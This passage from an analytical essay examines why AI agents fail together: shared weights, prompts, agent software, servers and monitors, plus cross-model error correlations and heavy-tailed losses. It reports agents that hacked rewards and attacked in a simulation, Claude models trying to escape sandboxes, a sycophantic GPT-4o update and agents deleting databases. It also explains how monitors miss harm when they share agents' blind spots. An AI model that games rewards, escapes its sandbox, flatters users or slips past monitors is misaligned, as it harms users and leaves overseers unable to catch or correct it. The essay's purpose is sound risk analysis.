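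On all these tasks, longer reasoning and longer sequences of actions went with greater incoherence. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of this, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but about equally accurate. Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less coherent on the hardest. When the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure for finding a function's minimum, increasing the network's size reduced bias much faster than variance. They expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

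When a task has only two outcomes, success or failure, incoherence translates directly into a statement about copies. If a model fails a task with probability r, its mean squared error is r, its squared bias is r² and its variance is r(1 − r). Over many tasks, the incoherence is

1 − E(r²)/E(r),

where E again stands for the average. The fraction E(r²)/E(r) is the chance that a second copy fails a task which a first copy has just failed. An incoherence of 0.7 would therefore mean that the second copy also fails 30 percent of the time. The SWE-bench measure is of this kind, since each automatic test either passes or fails.

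Scattered errors can cancel out. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts for independent draws, while the bias stayed the same. Comparing answers from several copies therefore gives a user considerable protection against variance. The researchers add that this is often impractical for agents acting in the world, because averaging can't undo an action such as deleting a database.

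These results are evidence that copies don't always make identical mistakes, but copies can also fail together by making different ones. If copies of a model spread their answers to a four-option question evenly over the three wrong options, the model would score as highly incoherent even though every copy failed. Likewise, the sudden fleet could lose its 36,500 databases through hundreds of different mistakes. Even if incoherence on a yes-or-no trigger task were 0.7, about 30,000 of every 100,000 copies that encountered the trigger would fail.

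The benchmarks also differ from the incidents in that Hägele and colleagues believe the goals behind their tasks were well specified. They worry that consistent bias would come to dominate as models improve where training rewards the wrong thing, and they conclude that research on reward hacking deserves more emphasis. The model that attacked in Anthropic's Hugging Face simulation had learned to hack rewards.

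### Misalignment that depends on context

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a wide range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only on particular inputs. The blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the document's definition of misalignment as a latent property of "a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context. Under this definition, a model can be aligned in one conversation and misaligned in the next. An April 2026 risk update from Anthropic had already included a section on "coherent and context-dependent misalignment".

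A pervasive fault may well do more total harm than a context-dependent one with the same failure rate per task. But if its r is roughly the same in every context, it produces independent failures, and testers soon find it. A model that hides its aims is an exception, because its copies might wait and act together. A context-dependent fault can have an r near zero in almost every test and near one under its trigger, so a model with a good average record can still be exposed to a common shock. The recklessness of Mythos 5 was partly context-dependent. Before its release, Anthropic had never tested it on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets.

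Anderson cites the Hugging Face incident in warning that such faults could turn many agents at once. Anderson thinks the incident suggests that when one instance becomes misaligned within a context, others are likely to follow, so people should give more weight to "sudden turns" by large groups of agents. Anderson believes such goal-driven behaviour could pose an existential risk if it remains strong in future models.

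The replay experiments support part of this argument, because copies placed in the same bad situation mostly continued in the same direction. The Hugging Face incident is weaker support for the rest, because its agents could talk to one another, many had impossible tasks, and those on the board had largely selected themselves. Anderson acknowledges that the strength of the spread is unclear and that different explanations of such failures imply different amounts of correlation. The essay also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who studied the spread of harmful ideas between agents and found the risks easy to mitigate at present. The quantity g, which is how often a trigger in ordinary work would reach a large share of a fleet, is still unknown.

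Anderson considers Anthropic's view of present risks broadly reasonable, but expects many of the August report's arguments to weaken as models improve. One of the report's arguments is particularly sensitive to correlation. The argument is that a model misbehaving inside the company would probably try many times, that monitors could see many of the attempts, and that staff would probably catch at least one and limit any reversible harm. This works well for attempts spread over several weeks. If thousands of copies meet the trigger within an hour, staff are even more likely to catch one, but by then the others may have finished.

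## What besides shared weights makes agents fail together?

Besides weights, instances share system prompts (standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of every user's request), the software that runs the agent, the tools it calls, the documents it reads and the servers that compute its answers. A fault in any of these can expose many instances to the same trigger, which increases g, the share of the fleet that a trigger reaches. It can also corrupt the computation, so that instances mishandle contexts they would normally handle well.

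Some faults cause loss of service, in which instances stop or return errors, and others cause harmful action, in which instances keep working and do damage. This difference can matter more than the number of instances involved. If the agents in the sudden fleet had all stopped for an afternoon, their customers would have lost time but kept their databases. People also notice an outage within minutes, while a fleet that still produces plausible work can do damage for weeks. Loss of service is dangerous mainly when an agent stops halfway through a delicate task or when nobody else can do its work.

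### Instructions and agent software

A developer can change a system prompt without retraining the model, and the new text reaches every instance that uses the prompt almost at once. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had three faults from such changes in 2025. In February, an employee added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation (Fortune, 2025). In May, after someone made an unauthorised edit, Grok answered a question about a baseball player's salary by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

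xAI gave a fuller explanation of the third fault, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to software that Grok depends on brought back a set of obsolete instructions. They encouraged Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about causing offence. Grok repeated extremist views from the threads it was replying to, and sometimes praised Hitler without any prompting.

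The update stayed live for 16 hours. The instructions presumably reached nearly every reply Grok wrote on X in that time, but only some replies were extremist, partly because the outcome depended on the thread it was replying to. In the earlier notation, g was close to 1 and h was lower. xAI stopped the harm by switching the bot off, deliberately accepting a loss of service instead.

Agent software determines what the model sees and how long it reasons before acting. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three faults in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in March and April 2026. The first began when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make the agent faster. Most users kept the new setting even after the company made it easier to see and change. A default can therefore affect most of a fleet even when every user can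 change it.

The second fault was a bug that deleted the agent's earlier reasoning. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software cleared it at every later turn as well. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, but it was more worrying than a crash because the agent kept editing files and calling tools with less and less record of why.

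The third fault was a line in the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. It lowered scores on one evaluation by 3 percent for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic also lists Sonnet 4.6 as affected. Switching between these models inside Claude Code would not have removed the fault. Customers would have avoided all three faults if they had connected their own software directly to the same models.

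### Tools, documents and shared repositories

A tool connects an agent to a service such as email, a database or a payment system. If the tool breaks, the agent usually can't finish its task. A tool that returns wrong results or grants too much access is more dangerous, and it can mislead every agent that uses it, whichever model it runs on. The open internet connection behind Anthropic's security incidents was a fault of this kind.

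In a hypothetical case, an update to a popular database connector makes it show test and live databases under the same label. Agents at many firms then run their usual weekly clean-up and delete live data. The agents' developers could search the models for a fault and find none.

A document can affect more agents when more of them read it. A post on X affected only the replies that Grok wrote in that thread, but a widely used manual could enter the contexts of agents at hundreds of companies. Reid and colleagues describe a firm in which one agent processes new hires, another sets up their computer access and a third arranges their pay. If all three rely on a staff record that wrongly lists a trainee as a director, the trainee may get a director's access and salary, even if the agents run on different models and never exchange a message. Dates and world events can also be triggers, since a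 leap day or an election result may appear in the contexts of agents that share no software.

A shared code repository, like the one in Anderson's example, often contains a file of instructions that coding agents read before they start work. One bad line in that file can mislead every agent working in the repository. The file can also spread safeguards. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic added guidance to its own file so that changes intended for one model would apply only to that model.

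### Updates pushed to everyone

A new model version replaces one shared set of weaknesses with another, and if the developer releases it to all users at once, the new weaknesses appear everywhere at the same time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that the company rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, but the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

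Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) put the number of active users at 500 million, although the fault would have mattered in only some of their conversations. By Sunday, OpenAI knew the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Changing a shared system prompt can be the quickest way to repair a fleet because the change reaches every agent that uses it, which is also why a bad change can quickly break the fleet.

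Releasing the update in stages would have limited its reach, but only if someone had noticed the fault while the first group of users was testing it. The harm also depended on people following bad advice, which they could ignore. Agents that became equally eager to please might carry out a rash request before the user had second thoughts.

### Servers and cloud providers

Identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour, because other software and hardware use them to produce text. In August and September 2025, three bugs at this layer degraded Claude's answers. The table combines dates from Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), with details from Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

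| Bug | Models | Dates in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | Requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs |
| Output corruption | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, or syntax errors in code |
| Faulty word selection | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 26 August to 5 September; to 12 September for Opus 3 | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration |

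The routing error at first affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers caused more of them to go to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour of 31 August the share reached 16 percent. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The routing was also "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. This concentrated the poor answers in particular sessions, which is probably worse for agents than scattering them, because an agent that gets many steps in a row wrong has less correct work to recover from.

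Most customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were unaffected by the bugs. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two bugs did not reach outside platforms. Copies of the same model therefore failed on some platforms but not others, and several different models failed together because they shared Anthropic's servers.

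Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. This variety may have limited the damage from three infrastructure bugs, but it also made them harder to find. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company describing "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Standard evaluations also missed the problem because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The known effects were poor answers and broken code, not destructive actions, but the agents kept running throughout.

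Server faults more often cause loss of service. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* (2026) lists login, routing, rate limits and the allocation of computing capacity among the systems a provider runs around its models. A failure in any of these can stop instances even when nothing is wrong with their weights. In January 2026, for example, mismatched settings on Anthropic's servers sent too much traffic to some of them, and users of Opus 4.5 had about two hours of errors and poor service, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026).

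On 3 September 2026, three of the largest AI services had outages on the same morning. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Claude's began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at about 13:30. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI's began at about 14:43 and that the company had a fix in place by 15:17. SpaceXAI, which now develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic cited an unspecified infrastructure issue and OpenAI a routing error. Neither outlet found confirmation of a common cause.

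A link between the Claude and Grok outages is plausible. They began within minutes of each other, and ITPro notes that Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. But Anthropic has several other suppliers, and it did not say that the Memphis outage had affected it. The evidence linking OpenAI's outage to the other two is weaker, since it started more than an hour later and OpenAI gave its own explanation. Some users on X suggested that people leaving Grok and Claude had overloaded ChatGPT, which would be a form of contagion, but OpenAI did not mention extra traffic. Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare, whose networks carry much of the internet, reported no major incident at the time.

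Coincidence is also a reasonable explanation. If three services each had an outage on one day in ten, independently, all three would have one on the same day about every three years, though not always in the same hours. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) describes a similar cluster in November 2026, when JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Microsoft and the US aviation regulator all had technical failures within days. Americans filed nearly 6 million problem reports in a week, the most in a year. Yet the failures appeared largely unrelated, and there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with the usual five.

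### Monitors with the same blind spots

Many fleets have a monitor, often another language model, that reads the agents' actions and blocks or reports dangerous ones. A faulty monitor can interrupt service by blocking legitimate work. It is more dangerous when it fails in the same contexts as the agents, because harmful actions then get through.

Let m(c) be the chance that the monitor misses a harmful action in context c. If the agent's and monitor's random errors are independent within each context, the chance that an instance does harm and the monitor misses it is the average of r(c)m(c), which equals

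E(r)E(m) + Cov(r, m).

A developer who multiplies the two average failure rates leaves out their covariance across contexts. If the contexts that mislead the agent also tend to mislead the monitor, the covariance is positive and more harm gets through than she expects.

Suppose a monitor misses 1 percent of ordinary failures, and a common shock makes 50,000 instances fail. If the monitor performs as usual, it misses 500 of them. If the shock also impairs the monitor so that it misses 80 percent, the number missed is 40,000. Before the shock, the monitor would have the same record in either case, having caught 99 percent of failures.

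Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns of the same problem when AI models judge other models' work. It suggests treating unanimity in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible warning sign. This is sensible, but the essay does not measure how often a monitor misses the same things as the agents it watches.

The training and pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-4o update probably shared a blind spot of this kind. One of the update's new training signals rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI then tested the model on a small number of users, and it scores such tests partly by thumbs-up ratings, so a model trained to win approval will tend to do well on them. OpenAI acknowledges that the test lacked the right signals and that the company had no release evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI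 gave more weight to the positive results from users.

Human and AI reviewers can also miss the same bug because they lack the same information. The bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning passed several human and automated reviews. When Anthropic later reran its automated review with all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic does not say that the original reviewers missed it for the same reason, and a test on one bug is weak evidence about either model. But Anthropic responded by giving its reviewer access to more repositories, which suggests that missing context was part of the problem.

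### How weak layers combine

Several of these incidents needed more than one cause. OpenAI believes that changes that had each looked beneficial may have made GPT-4o sycophantic only when combined. Anthropic's word-selection bug had existed for months, but a workaround for a related problem hid it until engineers removed the workaround. Microsoft's email outage in November 2026, as Walker describes it, involved an old software bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity. Testing each change or component separately might not reveal such a combination.

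A simple model shows how modest faults can compound. Suppose that 100,000 instances share five layers, one of which is the weights. Each layer independently malfunctions one day in ten, quadrupling the fleet's failure rate. On other days it multiplies the rate by two-thirds, so its average multiplier is 1. The fleet still averages ten failures a day, but only about 1.3 on days when all five layers work well.

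If only one layer varied, an instance would be twice as likely as average to fail on a day when another instance failed. The factor of two is the average of the squared multiplier, 0.1 × 4² + 0.9 × (2/3)². With five independent layers these factors multiply, so the second failure is 2⁵, or 32, times as likely. The failure correlation ρ is still only about 0.003, but about once in six years at least four layers have a bad day together, and about 1,700 or more instances fail.

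In this model, two instances with different weights still share the other four layers. Even if the two AI models had no weakness in common, a failure in one instance would make a failure in the other 16 times as likely as average. Real layers may not be independent or equally important, but the incidents show that a fault can remain after the AI model is changed. The Claude outage of 3 September affected Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 together, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. Even a company that used Grok and kept Claude as its backup could have found both unavailable that morning, whether or not the two outages had the same cause.

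## Do different models fail independently of one another?

In tests on written questions, models from different companies tend to get the same questions wrong, and they choose the same wrong answer far more often than chance would explain. On such questions, a second model therefore tends to catch fewer of the first one's mistakes than their different weights might suggest. Researchers disagree about whether the shared errors mean much more than that some questions are hard.

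*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which small language models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, and the errors in answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.591. The effective sample size of N answers is about N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between their errors, so 30 answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from different models are worth about 1.65. Using different models therefore helps, but much less than it would if their errors were independent.

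### The main measurements

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer in 60 percent of their joint errors on average, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually have ten options, the average was 42.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent expected from random choice. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same answer in 99.87 percent of their joint errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between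 the two models.

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs with the same basic architecture and pairs with more accurate models. On HELM, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5. Accurate models therefore made similar errors even when different companies had built them.

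This measure covers only the questions that both models get wrong, so it can't show how often they fail together. Two models' failures could be unrelated, and the models could still choose the same tempting wrong answer on the few questions that both miss. If a company takes a majority vote of its models' outputs, matching errors can outvote the right answer. Whether the errors match matters less when two agents have each destroyed a database, because the damage is the same either way.

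Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, then simulated a labour market. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so some of the agreement between models was correct.

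Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers every question and removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement or CAPA, is

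κ = (A − A₀)/(1 − A₀).

A is the observed agreement, meaning the chance that both models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. A₀ is the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and every question has m options, then

A₀ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1).

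The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong in the same way. For two models that are 80 percent accurate on four-option questions, A₀ is about 65 percent. If they actually agree 75 percent of the time, κ is 0.28. With two options, κ equals the failure correlation ρ for two equally accurate models that give definite answers.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. κ was higher in the more accurate groups. The researchers also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor from another company may therefore still share some of an agent's blind spots.

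The highest correlations between different companies' models come from a forecasting study. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro flagged the 27.1 percent of questions on which all three models were nearly certain and correct. Removing those questions raised the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78.

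The definition of error is a bigger problem than leakage. Both models' errors are measured against the same outcome, which makes the errors correlated even if the forecasts are not. Suppose half of all questions resolve to yes, and two forecasters each toss a coin to choose between 25 and 75 percent. Their forecasts are independent, but their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Spiro notes that the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but takes that range from earlier research, not from these 568 questions. The study shows that the three models were often wrong together, but it is weak evidence that they reason alike.

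In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which models will fail together. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' texts became when compressed together, since texts that share many patterns compress well together. They corrected for how often each character appeared, so that the measure reflected the order of the text. They then gave the models ten unrelated benchmarks and measured how much more often than chance each of the 703 pairs gave the same wrong answer.

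Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models that wrote more differently failed together less often. After they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The effect is modest, but the comparison included recent models such as GPT-5.6, and the texts used to predict the failures came from different tasks than the failures did. The excess of joint failures fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar, so even the least similar pairs failed together more than the baseline predicted.

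### Why hard questions produce joint failures

Models can fail together without sharing a hidden defect if some questions are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved this for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Engineers had hoped that such programs would fail independently, as separate pieces of hardware often do.

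Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. For language models, x is a question and θ(x) is its difficulty, the share of models that get it wrong. Suppose that two models fail independently given the question, so that learning that one got it wrong doesn't change the chance that the other did. The calculation is then the same as for a fleet whose failure rate Q changes from day to day, with questions in place of days. Both models fail on a randomly chosen question with probability E[θ²], while independence over the whole test would give (E[θ])².

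The difference is the variance of θ, which is an average of squares and so can't be negative:

0 ≤ E[(θ − E[θ])²] = E[θ²] − (E[θ])².

Joint failure is therefore more common than independence predicts unless every question is equally hard.

The table gives an example in which two models are independent on every question.

| Questions | Share of the test | A given model fails | Both models fail |
|---|---|---|---|
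| Easy | 80% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard | 20% | 80% | 64% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 13% |

If the two models in the example failed independently, each failing on 20 percent of questions, both would fail on 4 percent. Instead, both fail on 13 percent, and ρ is 0.56. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that one program's failure suggests the input is difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too. In the example, each model fails on 65 percent of the questions the other fails on, compared with 20 percent of all questions.

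The rough-estimation experiments show the same effect within a single model. Across all questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. After *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* removed the average error for each question and run, the correlation was between −0.010 and 0.032. Repeated answers to a question shared an error in the same direction, and apart from that error they were practically independent.

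Difficulty could also explain why better models have more similar errors. If both models in the example stop failing on easy questions but still fail as often on hard ones, ρ rises from 0.56 to 0.76, even though they are no more alike on any given question. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant reason for the trend, but they describe this analysis as preliminary.

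Ignoring variation in difficulty can make a backup look much better than it is. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99 percent of inputs cause no program to fail, and the rest each cause at most a tenth of programs to fail. An engineer who assumed independence would calculate that a majority vote among five programs fails less than once in a billion runs, but reaching that target would take 17 programs. The problem remains when AI writes the programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), programs by different coding agents failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence.

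### The dispute over the baseline

Researchers use "monoculture" to mean reliance on one model, or on several that behave alike. Whether the measured correlations are evidence of a monoculture depends on how much we would expect models to agree without one. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges Kim and colleagues' study by reanalysing the two leaderboards it used. Nikhil Garg is an author of both studies.

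Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

Φ(as + d),

where s is the model's skill, d is how easy the question is, a is how strongly skill affects success on it, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The researchers fitted these numbers to the data, predicted every answer, and measured whether the remaining errors were correlated. When they treated all questions as equally difficult, they found strong correlations like those in the earlier studies. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

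*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper published by Future Shock, reports a similar contrast. Over 27,842 questions, the median CAPA was 0.498, while the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. These are different statistics, so difficulty may not account for the whole drop. Only about 4 percent of the possible model pairs shared enough questions to be included, and outsiders cannot repeat the full analysis from the published data. Zinner also tested ten models on 1,500 new questions and found a small positive dependence of 0.068 between model families after the adjustment.

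A second experiment by Jo and colleagues shows that the estimated correlation between models depends on which other models are included, so a low estimate doesn't establish that monoculture is mostly an illusion. They began with only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training. After they adjusted for difficulty, the correlations among these models looked like noise. As they added models from other companies, the estimated correlations among the OpenAI models rose, although those models' answers had not changed.

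The method infers a question's difficulty from the models' answers. If every model in the sample has the same gap in its training, they all fail the questions that depend on it, and the method counts those questions as hard. Only testing a model without the gap would show otherwise. Jo and colleagues therefore warn that monoculture is hardest to measure when it exists. The same problem affects *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which attributes the largest component of shared error among AI judges, 29.2 percent of the total, mainly to difficulty. That component tracks the number of judges that got each item wrong, which shared training would also increase.

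Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation. Suppose two models fail on the same tenth of the questions. An analyst can set the baseline failure probability for both models to 1 on those questions and 0 on all others. Each outcome is then certain once the question is known, so one model's failure adds no information about the other's. The models therefore count as independent, even though they always fail together.

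How much the baseline should explain depends on what the analyst wants to know, so the data alone can't determine it. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing several reasonable baselines in advance, testing a varied set of models, and investigating any differences between the results. When they did this for the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects. They concluded that some monoculture exists there, but could not decide whether it does in HELM, which includes fewer kinds of model.

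Failures of different models are probably partly correlated. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found real similarity between them, but it was rare for every model to reject the same person. Rewording the prompt made even a single model's predictions somewhat more varied.

### What an operator needs to know

An operator with two models should first find out how often both fail on the work they will do. In the example with easy and hard questions, both fail on 13 percent of questions, and the operator has to deal with those failures whatever caused them. An adjusted correlation of zero could mislead her into preparing for only 4 percent. The adjustment is useful for working out what would reduce the 13 percent.

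If a task is hard for every model because the instructions are ambiguous or a necessary file is missing, adding another model will not help. The operator needs to clarify the instructions, supply the file or pass the task to a person. If the models fail because they learned the same error from similar training data, a model with different training might succeed.

Littlewood and colleagues describe a model by Littlewood and Miller that shows how much using two different development methods could help. It gives each method its own difficulty function. If programs from the two methods fail independently on each input, the chance that both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their difficulty functions. The same formula applies to an agent and its monitor.

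Suppose models A and B each still fail on 80 percent of their hard questions and 5 percent of the rest, but A's hard fifth of the test does not overlap with B's. Each model fails on 20 percent of questions, as before. But both fail on only 1.75 percent, less than the 4 percent that independence would give, because the covariance is now negative. An operator who wants a useful second model should therefore look for one that succeeds where the first fails. Choosing a model from a different company is only a rough way to find one.

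A second model trained on the same data may repeat the first model's errors. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors that come from the training data from errors that come from chance events during training. If the data contain no qualified applicants from a small group, for example, every model trained on them may reject such applicants. More data would help. If the data are adequate and the error came from chance, retraining with fresh randomness can produce a model that gets the case right. Cohen and colleagues proved their results for simple yes-or-no classification, but missing data could affect language models in the same way.

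### From exam questions to agents

Exam studies give every model the same questions, while agents in a fleet mostly work on different tasks. A correlation of 0.5 between two models' exam errors therefore does not mean ρ is 0.5 in a fleet that uses both. It is better evidence about what happens when one trigger reaches both models. Even then, the correlation may not carry over to agents' dangerous failures, which are rare, while exam errors are common. Two models could miss many of the same chemistry questions and still differ in whether they would delete a customer's data to finish a job.

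Studies of agents find similar kinds of failure in different models. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes four patterns of failure that appeared in several model families across 900 runs. For example, agents guessed how a database was organised without looking, or replaced a missing item with a plausible alternative. However, the study is qualitative and does not measure how often two models fail on the same task.

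How similar agents' failures look depends partly on how finely researchers classify them. *ProbeAgent* (2026) covers 22 combinations of model and agent software and sorts 961 failures into eight broad categories, one of which, incomplete work, contains 264. Grouping by specific error splits those 264 into 163 groups, and the largest group among all 961 failures has only 11. Some specific errors persisted when the model or software changed. Broad categories may still matter more to an operator, because two agents that make different errors can both leave a data transfer unfinished and cause the same loss.

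Two other results suggest that whether models fail together depends heavily on the trigger. When Zinner gave models severely conflicting instructions, joint failures became about 4.3 times as frequent, even though the models' failures on ordinary questions were only weakly dependent. This was a deliberate stress test, so it does not show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work. By contrast, when Anthropic gave three Claude models tasks they could not finish inside their sandbox, the models differed widely in how often they tried to get out, although they come from one company and would probably share many errors on an exam. A second model may therefore avoid a shock that affects most copies of the first, but an operator would have to test both on that kind of trigger to find out.

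## How bad could the worst failure be?

A day's total damage depends on how many instances fail and how much each failure costs. If K instances fail and the i-th failure costs Xᵢ, the total is

S = X₁ + X₂ + ... + X_K.

The total can be disastrous because a common shock makes K very large, or because a single X is enormous. An agent that deletes a corner shop's order history might cost the owner a few thousand dollars, while one that deletes a payment company's ledger could cost many thousands of times as much. In The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could cope with one loss of $400 million, but not with thousands of claims that stem from the same AI provider's mistake.

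If the costs are independent of one another and of K, the variance of the total is

Var(S) = Var(K) E(X)² + E(K) Var(X).

Correlation between instances increases Var(K), which increases the first term. The second term depends on how much the costs vary from one failure to another, and it can be huge even when every failure is independent.

### When one loss outweighs the rest

Suppose that no failure costs less than $1,000, and that the chance of a cost above x is

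P(X > x) = (1,000/x)^α.

This is a Pareto distribution with tail index α. A smaller α means a fatter tail. With an α of 1.5, losses above $100,000 are a thousand times rarer than losses above $1,000, and the average loss is $3,000. An exponential distribution with the same average, P(X > x) = e^(−x/3,000), has a much thinner tail. Losses above x become 2.7 times rarer with each $3,000 increase in x.

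The largest of n losses is typically near the amount that one loss in n exceeds. That amount is 1,000 × n^(1/α) dollars for the Pareto distribution, but only 3,000 × ln n dollars for the exponential.

| Distribution of losses | Largest of 1,000 | Largest of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, average $3,000 | $21,000 | $41,000 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | $100,000 | $10 million |
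| Pareto, α = 1 | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Pareto, α = 0.65 | $41 million | $1.7 trillion |

The steady fleet described at the start has about 3,650 independent failures a year, which cost about $11 million in total at an average of $3,000 each. If the costs are exponential, the yearly total almost never differs from that by more than 10 percent. If they follow the Pareto distribution with an α of 1.5, a single failure costs more than $11 million about once in 300 years. Because this distribution has such a fat tail, an exceptionally bad yearly total nearly always comes from one huge loss, whereas with exponential costs it would take many losses that were all somewhat larger than usual.

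A Pareto distribution has a finite mean only if α is above 1, and a finite variance only if α is above 2. Infinite variance makes estimated averages unreliable. Making an estimated average ten times as precise takes 100 times as much data when the variance is finite, but about 1,000 times as much when α is 1.5.

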